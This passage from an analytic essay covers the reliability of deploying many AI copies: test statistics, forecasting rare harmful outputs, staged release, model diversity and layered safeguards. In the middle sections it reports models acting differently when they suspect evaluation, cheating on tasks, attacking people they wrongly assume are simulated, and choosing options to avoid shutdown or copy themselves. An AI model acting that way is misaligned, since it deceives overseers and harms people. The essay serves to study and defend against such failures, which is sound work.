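independent trials. For example, 100 prompts run 100 times each make 10,000 runs, but with ρ at 0.5 they are worth only 198 trials. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on p is 1.5%, not 0.03%. Even a million runs per prompt would be worth no more than 200 trials, whereas 10,000 different prompts run once each would count in full.

This correction describes the precision of an average, but it also gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a test without failures provides. If failure rates followed the beta distribution described earlier, the same 10,000 runs would provide as much evidence as about 520 independent trials. Determining ρ is harder, because a test without failures provides no estimate of it. The operator can use a value from a more common kind of failure, or assume that ρ is 1 and count prompts instead of runs.

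Whether to count repeated runs as independent can matter more than any other part of the assessment. Tunctürk and colleagues tested agents that read chemical hazard statements. They had 267 usable runs but only nine chemicals, so they put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. Their best agent never failed in 90 runs. Their highest estimate of its failure probability was 3.6% when they treated every run as independent and 34% when they counted each chemical once.

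### Why testing cannot reach the lowest limits

Safety engineers had this argument decades ago about the requirement that aircraft software have a failure rate below 10^−9 per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) justified the figure with arithmetic like Peto's. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They thought the requirement was reasonable but saw no way to show that complex software met it.

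In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

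Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the software less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time was almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, for a 3.6-fold improvement. They also cited data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Among a million copies with separate inputs, a fault that rare would cause an error about every two days.

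A long run without failure also gives limited evidence that a much longer run will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run for some time without failure, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. More generally, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). Suppose 1,000 copies work for a month without failure and the operator then runs a million for a month. The formula gives about a 0.1% chance that none of them fails. Someone who already had good reason to trust the model would estimate a higher chance, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier reason, not the test.

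AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run a million copies of a system, which would cut Butler and Finelli's 114 years of testing to just over one. Butler and Finelli had assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten test systems. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for recognising failures could be trusted.

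For AI agents, the second of those doubts is serious. Nobody can read 300 million transcripts, so another program has to judge them. If that program raises one false alarm per million transcripts, people have 300 cases to check, which is manageable. If it misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects some kind of failure, a clean result puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

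Doubts about whether tests are independent have a similar effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure contains no faults. Each test the system passes raises the assessor's confidence that it meets its target. But if the assessor suspects that the tests are correlated, that confidence levels off below certainty, however many tests the system passes.

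### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test usually can't distinguish a prompt that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts from one that never does, because both pass. Jones and colleagues found a way to use this difference to forecast risks in deployments up to several hundred times larger than the test.

They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, q(x). They can estimate it by sampling many answers, but that is slow for rare behaviour. In most experiments, they instead choose one harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model would produce it. This takes a single pass, even when the probability is far too small to observe by sampling.

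Next they rank the queries by risk. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few riskiest queries, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones than any in the test. To predict how much riskier, they use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. They convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and plot it against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Theory suggests that the highest scores should fall close to a straight line, and in their data they do. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

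Suppose the riskiest query in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

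Finally, Jones and colleagues combine the measured and forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. They find that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one, because many small probabilities add up.

They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some of only 100 queries, the typical error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the overall chance of failure from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 300 on the same task. It also underestimated the riskiest query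 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

They also tried the method on behaviour closer to an agent's misconduct. They used a language model to help write 100,000 system prompts, each giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a different job and personality. They then asked it two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50%. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

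Errors of this size are tolerable for deciding which risks to work on first, but too large for certifying that a limit is met, unless the forecast is far below it. The forecasts also cover a modest range. A million copies that each handle 100 queries a day produce 100 million queries daily, 100,000 times as many as a test of 1,000, and a line fitted to ten points has to hold across that whole range. If failure rates have a ceiling, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for many jailbreaks, the line will eventually overestimate the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has since addressed the same problem of risks that appear only at scale.

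The most important assumption is that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it as its abilities grow.

### Errors that affect every copy at once

If a test understates how dangerous a model is, every copy is more dangerous than the operator thinks by the same factor, whereas a doctor who misjudges one cell is wrong only about that cell.

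The simplest cause is a test with the wrong mix of inputs. The three agents that Tunctürk and colleagues tested never failed in 58 runs on chemicals with a single hazard statement, but failed in 37 of 209 runs on chemicals with several. An assessor who had tested only the first group would have reported an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, but the agents failed 18% of the time on the second group. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued that the reliability of ordinary software always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

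Another cause is testing agents alone when they will work together. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures, and no number of solo trials will reveal cheating that a copy learns from its teammates.

The third cause, which has no counterpart in cells, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If a thousand employees took the same covert test, some would guess its purpose and others would not, and the differences between them might reveal the problem. Copies of a model all have the same tendency to guess, so comparing them is less likely to reveal it.

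That tendency is now strong. In 96% of cases tested for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing what it does. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), cites a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic looked inside the model during its safety audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

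*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some direct evidence on the size of the effect. peralice added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 is told about could understate its cheating about fivefold, while the same test of Fable 5.1 would have been roughly right.

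More trials do not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects a test in 96% of trials but never in real use. Only the other 4% of trials are then evidence about real use. Of the 300 million clean trials that seemed to support a limit of 10^−8, only 12 million would count, and the limit they support would be 2.5 × 10^−7. If the model suspected a test in every trial, the trials would not support any limit.

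Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An operator should therefore count such failures in full, but discount clean results from trials that the model may have recognised as tests.

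### Releasing copies in stages

Since tests can mislead in all these ways, the most trustworthy evidence comes from real work, which an operator can gather while the population is still small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", Bishop and colleagues' formal version of this approach for self-driving cars. Safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction over a limited future period, and that prediction justifies the next stage.

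Suppose an operator wants to run a million payment agents, and its staff can repair 20 botched payments a day. If failures are independent and average ten a day, the chance of more than 20 in a day is about 0.2%, so the operator sets the limit at an average of ten. For a million agents, that limit is a failure probability p of 10^−5 per agent per day. Each stage of the rollout lasts ten days and has ten times as many copies as the one before.

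| Stage | Copies | Days of work by all copies | Upper bound on p after no failures | Upper bound on p after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.92% |
| First release | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.092% |
| Second release | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.0092% |
| Third release | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00092% |

Four failures in a stage give an upper bound of 9.2 failures a day at the next size, and five give 10.5. The rule is therefore to continue after four or fewer failures and stop at the fifth. A model with a p of 10^−4 would cause 100 failures a day at full size. It would very probably pass the first release, where it averages one failure, but would have only a 3% chance of passing the second, where it averages ten.

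The operator should write down the stopping rules before the first release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a failure away. The rules should cover the timing of failures as well as their total number. If four failures in ten days is typical, the chance of three or more independent failures on any given day is less than 1%, so three in a day is a good reason to pause and look for a common cause. A failure that does lasting harm, or that leads another copy to fail, should stop every copy. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecasting how much longer the deployment can safely continue, which could give a warning before any failure occurs.

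This schedule works because the operator can repair some failures. If the aim were instead to keep the daily risk of any copy failing at or below 1%, each tenfold step would need 3,000 days without a failure. Staged release can't establish a limit that strict, so an operator facing failures that require it needs some other protection.

It also provides little evidence about common causes. If a trigger reaches every copy on the same day, ten clean days are only ten trials, whether 1,000 copies are running or 100,000. They leave an upper bound of 26% on the daily probability of a common-cause failure, and lowering that to 1% takes about 300 days at any population size. A trigger that arises once in 100 days on average has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing during the three releases. If it does, it hits at most 100,000 copies rather than a million, which is the main benefit of going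 slowly. The operator can improve the odds of finding such a trigger by creating rare situations, such as an outage or a tool that returns bad data. Each stage should also connect the copies as they will be connected at full size, because r can grow with the population.

An older version of the model should stay ready to run throughout. Otherwise, stopping the new version means stopping the service, and the people in charge will hesitate to do it. The operator needs to keep enough computing capacity for the switch and check that the older version can read the files and memories the new one has written. Switching back won't fix a fault in a shared tool or prompt, or one that both versions have.

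An update restarts the process because it changes all the copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad the result might be, and that only a long run without failure can rule this out. A good record of past updates is weaker evidence than it seems. In a formula they give for an operator with no prior opinion, the chance that the next update will go well after n good ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 good updates, the chance that the next will be bad is still 4.5%, and it takes 98 to bring that down to 1%.

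Tunctürk and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment whenever the model, prompt or mix of uses changes, and releasing nothing until it passes. The operator can update the first 1,000 copies while the rest stay on the old version.

Some of the old evidence may carry over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyses a self-driving car moved to new operating conditions that are probably no more dangerous than the old ones. In its example, the car has completed 200 scenarios in the new conditions without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises the assessor's confidence that the car meets its safety target from 84% to 90%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing. New evidence counts for more, but it takes time to collect. On the schedule above, an operator that updates its model every two weeks would never get a version past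 10,000 copies.

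## Replacing identical copies with different models

Releasing copies in stages limits the damage while few are running, but once all of them are running, a single trigger can still make every copy fail. An operator can reduce this risk by dividing the work among several model families, each descended from a different base model or developer's line. Large failures then become rarer but small ones more frequent, so whether this is an improvement depends on which the operator wants to prevent.

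### More frequent but smaller failures

Suppose a model family has a 0.1% chance of a common-cause failure during some period. If that family makes up the whole population, there is a 0.1% chance that every copy fails. If the operator splits the copies equally among five such families, and the families fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. But each failure affects only a fifth of the copies, and the chance that all five families fail in the same period is 10^−15. The average number of failed copies is the same in both cases.

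The families are unlikely to fail completely independently, because they may use the same tools, read the same web pages and have learned from much of the same text. The last row of the table assumes that a tenth of each family's risk comes from causes that affect all five at once.

| Population | Some family fails | At least 40% of copies fail | Every copy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
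| Five independent families | 0.5% | 0.001% | effectively 0 |
| Five families, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.46% | 0.011% | 0.01% |

Adding more families does not protect against the tenth of failures that all families share. With fifty families instead of five, the chance of losing every copy would still be 0.01%, while the chance that at least one family fails would rise to 4.4%.

If a single failure is a disaster, as with the chlorine gas instructions, five families are nearly five times as dangerous as one. Likewise, if each family independently has a 10% chance of containing a latent fault, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. An operator who worries most about large failures gains from the split. On a frequency-severity line with a = 2, a failure a fifth as large is acceptable 25 times as often, but with five families it happens only about five times as often. With a = 1,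 the smaller size and higher frequency cancel out.

The number of families also matters. The support service fails once a tenth of its copies are down. With five equal families, the failure of any one takes down a fifth of the copies, so the service fails more than four times as often as with one family. With eleven, each family has about 9% of the copies, and the service survives the loss of any one. If a tenth of the risk is still common to all of them, the chance of losing two or more, which would bring the service down, is about 0.014%, or about a seventh of the risk of failure with a single family.

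These figures assume that the families handle separate jobs. If every job passes through all five in turn, a failure in any of them stops all the work. Securosis' *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* describes this mistake in web applications. Using different operating systems on separate desktop computers prevents one security hole from exposing them all, but using different components inside one application gives an attacker more ways into it.

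### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have worked on a similar idea, called N-version programming, since the late 1970s. Several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

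The method's promised gains depend on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an extensively checked program.

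Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. In fact, shared failures occurred on 1,255 tests, and on each of two tests eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a particular Irvine program also failed on every one of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

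About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the distance between the teams had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

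Voting still helped on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs that took a majority vote were about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so someone who has to rely on one particular group can't count on the average improvement.

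A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why programs from separate teams fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. This corresponds to q(x) for copies of a model, with the choice of programmer in place of random sampling, so the chance that two separately written programs both fail on the same input is

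(average of θ)² + Var(θ).

The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Teams can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone.

In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the formula gives 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many. Nearly all the failures occur on inputs that most programs get wrong, where a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program. Three programs voting would fail on 0.63% of inputs, slightly more than one program alone.

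Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A produces programs with difficulty θ_A(x) and method B produces programs with difficulty θ_B(x), the chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

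(average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does even better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and the covariance between the two universities in the 1986 experiment was positive. They still expect different methods to do better than separate teams using one method, provided the methods are equally good on average.

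Minor differences between copies are probably not enough to prevent correlated failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults behind such failures. Giving copies of one AI model different personas may be a similarly small change, since personas only partly reduced agreement between copies in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

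Using a different model can also fail to help if that model is weaker. Suppose a strong model fails a tenth of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. A weaker model fails a fifth of the time on those same inputs and half the time on another 1%. The weaker model fails mostly where the strong one succeeds, but the two fail together on two inputs in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 for two copies of the strong model. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues note that two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can beat any pair that includes the best method.

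### What models from different developers share

Language models now provide much larger samples than 27 student programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the recorded answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Pairs among the 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs among the 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

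Models from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement also rose by more than five points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. The most accurate models, which an operator would most like to use, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes. Similarly, Chen's 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 mathematics questions.

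Models from different companies can be even more similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An operator who used both models to catch mistakes would have had almost no protection on those questions.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model chosen at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Five or six firms ranking at random would exclude about as many, so the 20 firms gave applicants the equivalent of only five or six independent chances. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, since several models can correctly judge that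 an applicant doesn't suit the job.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Tieman and Markou, tests whether an operator can pick out less similar models without waiting for them to fail. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers, then compared the answers using a file-compression program. Two answers share some structure if they take up less space compressed together than separately. The researchers subtracted the similarity that would remain if each answer's bytes were shuffled, which left a measure of how differently two models put text together.

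They then ran the models five times on the questions from ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. With accuracy held fixed, difference in meaning alone predicted shared errors weakly or not at all.

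To measure the practical benefit of diversity, Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. The table compares the majority-vote answers of these groups with those of other groups whose members were equally accurate.

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Comparable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
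| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing the most diverse groups of five models removed about one wrong answer in ten. The number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by 0.39 per 100. Under a stricter rule that required four of the five to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the rest. These results come from benchmark questions, and nobody has yet shown that the diversity measure predicts shared failures among agents with tools. Tieman and Markou suspect that the benefit was small partly because current models differ so little.

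One likely reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured distillation's effect by estimating how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. For eight models, the number ranges from one, if a single attack works on all of them, to eight, if each model needs its own.

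| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The eight models still came from five developers after this training, so counting developers would not have revealed any change. Testing each model separately would also have understated the loss. In a separate group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%. Weaker individual models seem to explain only part of the group's decline.

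Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can pass traits from one model to another through training data in which the traits are invisible, if the two models share a base. They call this "subliminal learning." Filtering the data therefore doesn't guarantee that such models are free of each other's faults. An operator trying to limit common causes of failure should count them as one family, even if different companies sell them.

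A developer could also try to create diversity by training the same design several times. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse when this works. Training involves random choices. If a model fails on an input because of an unlucky choice, another training run may well get it right. If it fails because the data contain nothing relevant, retraining on the same data doesn't help. In their example, several firms use data that omit a small group of qualified people, so every firm's model may reject them.

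A group that makes up one in 1,000 cases will be missing from about 5% of datasets of 3,000 cases. If five models train on one such dataset, the chance that none of them trains on the group is 5%. If two models train on separate datasets, the chance that neither does is 0.25%. Different developers have their own data but draw on much of the same public text, so their models probably fall between these two situations.

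### The case for a single design

People in computer security had a similar argument two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that so many computers ran Microsoft software that one attack could disrupt critical infrastructure everywhere. They wrote that the goal "must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). An analyst quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that other operating systems had security holes too. Of the 29 advisories that a leading computer emergency team had issued the year before, 16 involved Linux or other open-source software. The analyst added that attackers would turn to any alternative that became popular.

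The two positions are compatible because using more designs creates more security flaws in total but exposes fewer machines to each one. The reply is strongest when a single break-in is enough to cause the harm, and weakest when the danger is that all the machines stop at once.

A single model family is also easier to test. Suppose an operator can run 15,000 independent trials and none of them fails. If the operator runs them all on one family, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 0.02%. If the operator divides them equally among five families, each gets 3,000 trials and its bound is 0.1%. The five families may be just as reliable as the single one, but the operator has weaker evidence that they are.

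Different models also take more work to repair. In Bishop's example, a fault causes ten failures on average before engineers remove it. Five model families with one such fault each would have fifty failures in total. Engineers would have to understand five models, and repairing one would not fix the others.

Keeping teams apart may even introduce faults. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using different versions of the software on its 777 airliner because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version. Boeing used different kinds of hardware instead.

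For an AI operator, the most serious objection to mixing models may be that the alternatives are worse. If the best family has a 0.1% chance of a common-cause failure and the next four have 0.3% each, splitting the copies equally among the five makes the average number of failed copies 2.6 times as high. The chance that at least one family fails rises from 0.1% to about 1.3%. The operator should stay with the best model unless losing the whole population would be much worse than losing a fifth of it.

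### Mixed crops and uniform bodies

In a passage reproduced by the digital rights group EDRi, Geer and colleagues compared software monoculture with monoculture in farming. A fungus adapted to one variety of wheat can spread quickly through a field of that variety, but in a mixed field many of its spores land on plants they can't infect. Honeybee colonies are similarly protected, because a queen mates with many males and her workers inherit different resistances to disease.

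Suppose a farmer plants five varieties in equal numbers, thoroughly mixed, and a fungus can infect only one of them. In the branching model, the reproduction number r is then a fifth of its value in a field of only the susceptible variety. An r of 3 becomes 0.6, and outbreaks die out. If the fungus can infect all five varieties, mixing them does not lower r.

The same applies to failures that spread among AI copies. Adding Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, to a population of more susceptible models would slow the spread of cheating. But an operator running only Opus 5.5 would gain no protection by adding the more susceptible models.

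A body suppresses cancer through protections common to its cells, such as the TP53 gene, and through defences that act on cells from outside. It does not rely on genetic variety among its cells. They start with the same genome, and much of the variety they later acquire consists of mutations, some of which lead to cancer. Mixed fields and insect colonies are therefore the better comparison for a population of different models, and they mainly concern failures that spread or that an attacker causes.

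The models also have to differ in how they respond to the same input. Tieman and Markou borrow the term "response diversity" from ecology, where it means variation in how species that do the same job respond to a disturbance. Five varieties of wheat may differ in height and colour, but if they are all susceptible to the same fungus, they have no response diversity to it. Likewise, five AI models can differ in price, size and writing style and still fail on the same input.

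### Choosing families by how they fail together

An operator should first work out how many copies it can lose at once, since that limits the share any one model family can have. Each candidate model must then be safe enough to run by itself. If only one meets that standard, adding others makes little sense.

The operator then needs to find out what the remaining candidates have in common. It should ask developers which base model they started from and which models' outputs they trained on, though they may not reveal this. It also has to check its own systems, since model families that share a harness, prompt or tool also share its faults.

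Records like these can rule out some combinations, but measuring how often the rest fail together requires a test. The operator should run every candidate several times on the same inputs, including ordinary work, outages, bad tool replies and known attacks. For models A and B, the quantity to compare is the average of q_A(x)q_B(x), the chance that both fail on the same input. The operator can estimate it by multiplying the two observed failure rates on each input and averaging the products. For two copies of the same model, the operator should count only pairs of different runs, because squaring the observed rate would also pair each run with itself.

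The following table gives invented results for three models on 1,000 inputs. The operator already uses model A. The models never fail on 970 of the inputs. Of the other 30, ten are hard in one way and twenty in another. The percentages are true failure probabilities, not observed rates, so squaring A's percentage for an input gives the chance that two copies of A both fail on it.

| Model | Developer | Failure rate on the ten | Failure rate on the twenty | Overall failure rate | Fails together with a copy of A |
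|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First company | 90% | 0% | 0.90% | 0.81% |
| B | Second company | 80% | 5% | 0.90% | 0.72% |
| C | First company | 10% | 50% | 1.10% | 0.09% |

Using model C alongside model A reduces joint failures ninefold, even though C comes from the same company as A and fails slightly more often. Model B is hardly better than another copy of A because it fails on nearly the same inputs. An operator choosing by brand would still pick B, which is as accurate as A and comes from a different company. If a single failure would be disastrous, C is the wrong choice because it fails more often by itself.

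Once the pairs look promising, the operator should count how often the whole group fails, since predictions from pairs can understate this. The count should use inputs that weren't used to choose the group, because with hundreds of thousands of possible groups, the one with the fewest joint failures in a test probably did well partly by luck. Tieman and Markou guarded against a similar problem by matching groups for accuracy on half of the questions and comparing their votes on the other half.

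Rare failures are harder to compare. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that all five families fail together in no more than 0.01% of situations, the figure in the first table of this section, an operator would have to test every family in the same 30,000 different situations and never see all five fail in one. An operator that can't run that many tests should assume that the families share a substantial part of the risk, and can use the compression measure as a weak additional guide.

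When the chosen families are about equally good, the operator should divide the copies evenly among them. Littlewood and Miller proved a version of this for systems in which one working program is enough. For example, splitting five programs among three equally good methods as two, two and one is better than splitting them as three, one and one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the rule does not apply to majority votes, where a mixture of methods can be worse than a single one.

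The families also need spare capacity. If one of five equal families stops, each of the others must take on 25% more work, and an overload could turn a partial failure into a total one. The operator should rehearse such a failure by switching off each family in turn.

The results apply only to the versions tested. A developer may train its next version on outputs from one of the other families, which could make their failures correlated even if the operator keeps the same suppliers. The operator should repeat the joint test before each update and avoid updating two families in the same week, so that a bad update affects only one of them at a time.

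## Adding checks that do not fail with the copies

Splitting the copies among several model families limits how many fail together, but does not stop a failed copy's output from causing harm. To prevent that harm, an operator needs checks that work after a copy has gone wrong, such as a reviewer, a test or a cap on spending. Every check misses some failures, so how much several checks help depends on whether they miss the same ones and whether the copies produce those failures.

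### How a body stacks its defences

A cell lineage must collect several mutations to become a cancer, and it must also get past other defences. The protein p53, encoded by the TP53 gene, can respond to damaged DNA by halting the cell's division, starting repairs or triggering the cell's death. Tissue structure also helps. *Resolving Peto's paradox* describes a proposal that long-lived animals renew their tissues from a few stem cells in separate compartments, which leaves fewer cells at risk and makes a mutant less likely to displace its neighbours. The immune system destroys some of the cancer cells that do arise.

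If these stages were independent, the chances of passing them would multiply, so one more stage that a developing cancer passed only once in 1,000 times would offset a thousandfold larger body. Real stages are easier to pass. In the colon model of Caulin and colleagues, a stem cell lineage has about a one-in-41 chance of acquiring any particular mutation by age 90, so one extra required mutation offsets a 41-fold increase in cells, and two offset an increase of about 1,700-fold. Raising the number of required mutations from six to eight gave the whale a 1.5% risk, slightly below the human level. In their second model, where cell lineages can also die out by chance, one extra mutation was enough.

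Immune surveillance alone could not control cancer. *Resolving Peto's paradox* modeled a mouse's colon scaled up to human size and lifespan. In one version of the model, the immune system would have to miss no more than seven cancer cells in a billion, which is far beyond anything observed, according to the paper.

Duplicating a defence doesn't necessarily add a layer. Elephants have 20 copies of TP53, but Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that 19 of them are altered duplicates that do not appear to switch on other genes as p53 normally does. Instead, they make the existing p53 system respond more strongly to DNA damage, so elephants seem to have a single, more sensitive defence rather than 20 separate ones.

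The layers can also share a cause of failure. *Lessons learnt from the clinico-genomic profiling of families with Li Fraumeni syndrome* explains that one inherited defect in TP53 weakens all three of p53's responses to damage. In skin, ultraviolet light from the sun causes mutations and, according to *Ultraviolet (UV) radiation*, also alters the function of immune cells. *Educational Case* notes that the light can also damage p53, although sunburnt skin cells normally protect the body by killing themselves. The same exposure can therefore start a cancer and weaken two of the defences against it.

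### What a shared cause does to a stack of safeguards

Suppose a failure causes harm only if it gets past three safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if 5% of each one's failures come from a single cause that disables all three (a beta factor of 5%), that cause alone defeats them 5% of 1% of the time, or 5 times in 10,000. Separate failures coincide less than once in a million times, so they barely change the total, which is roughly 500 times the independent figure.

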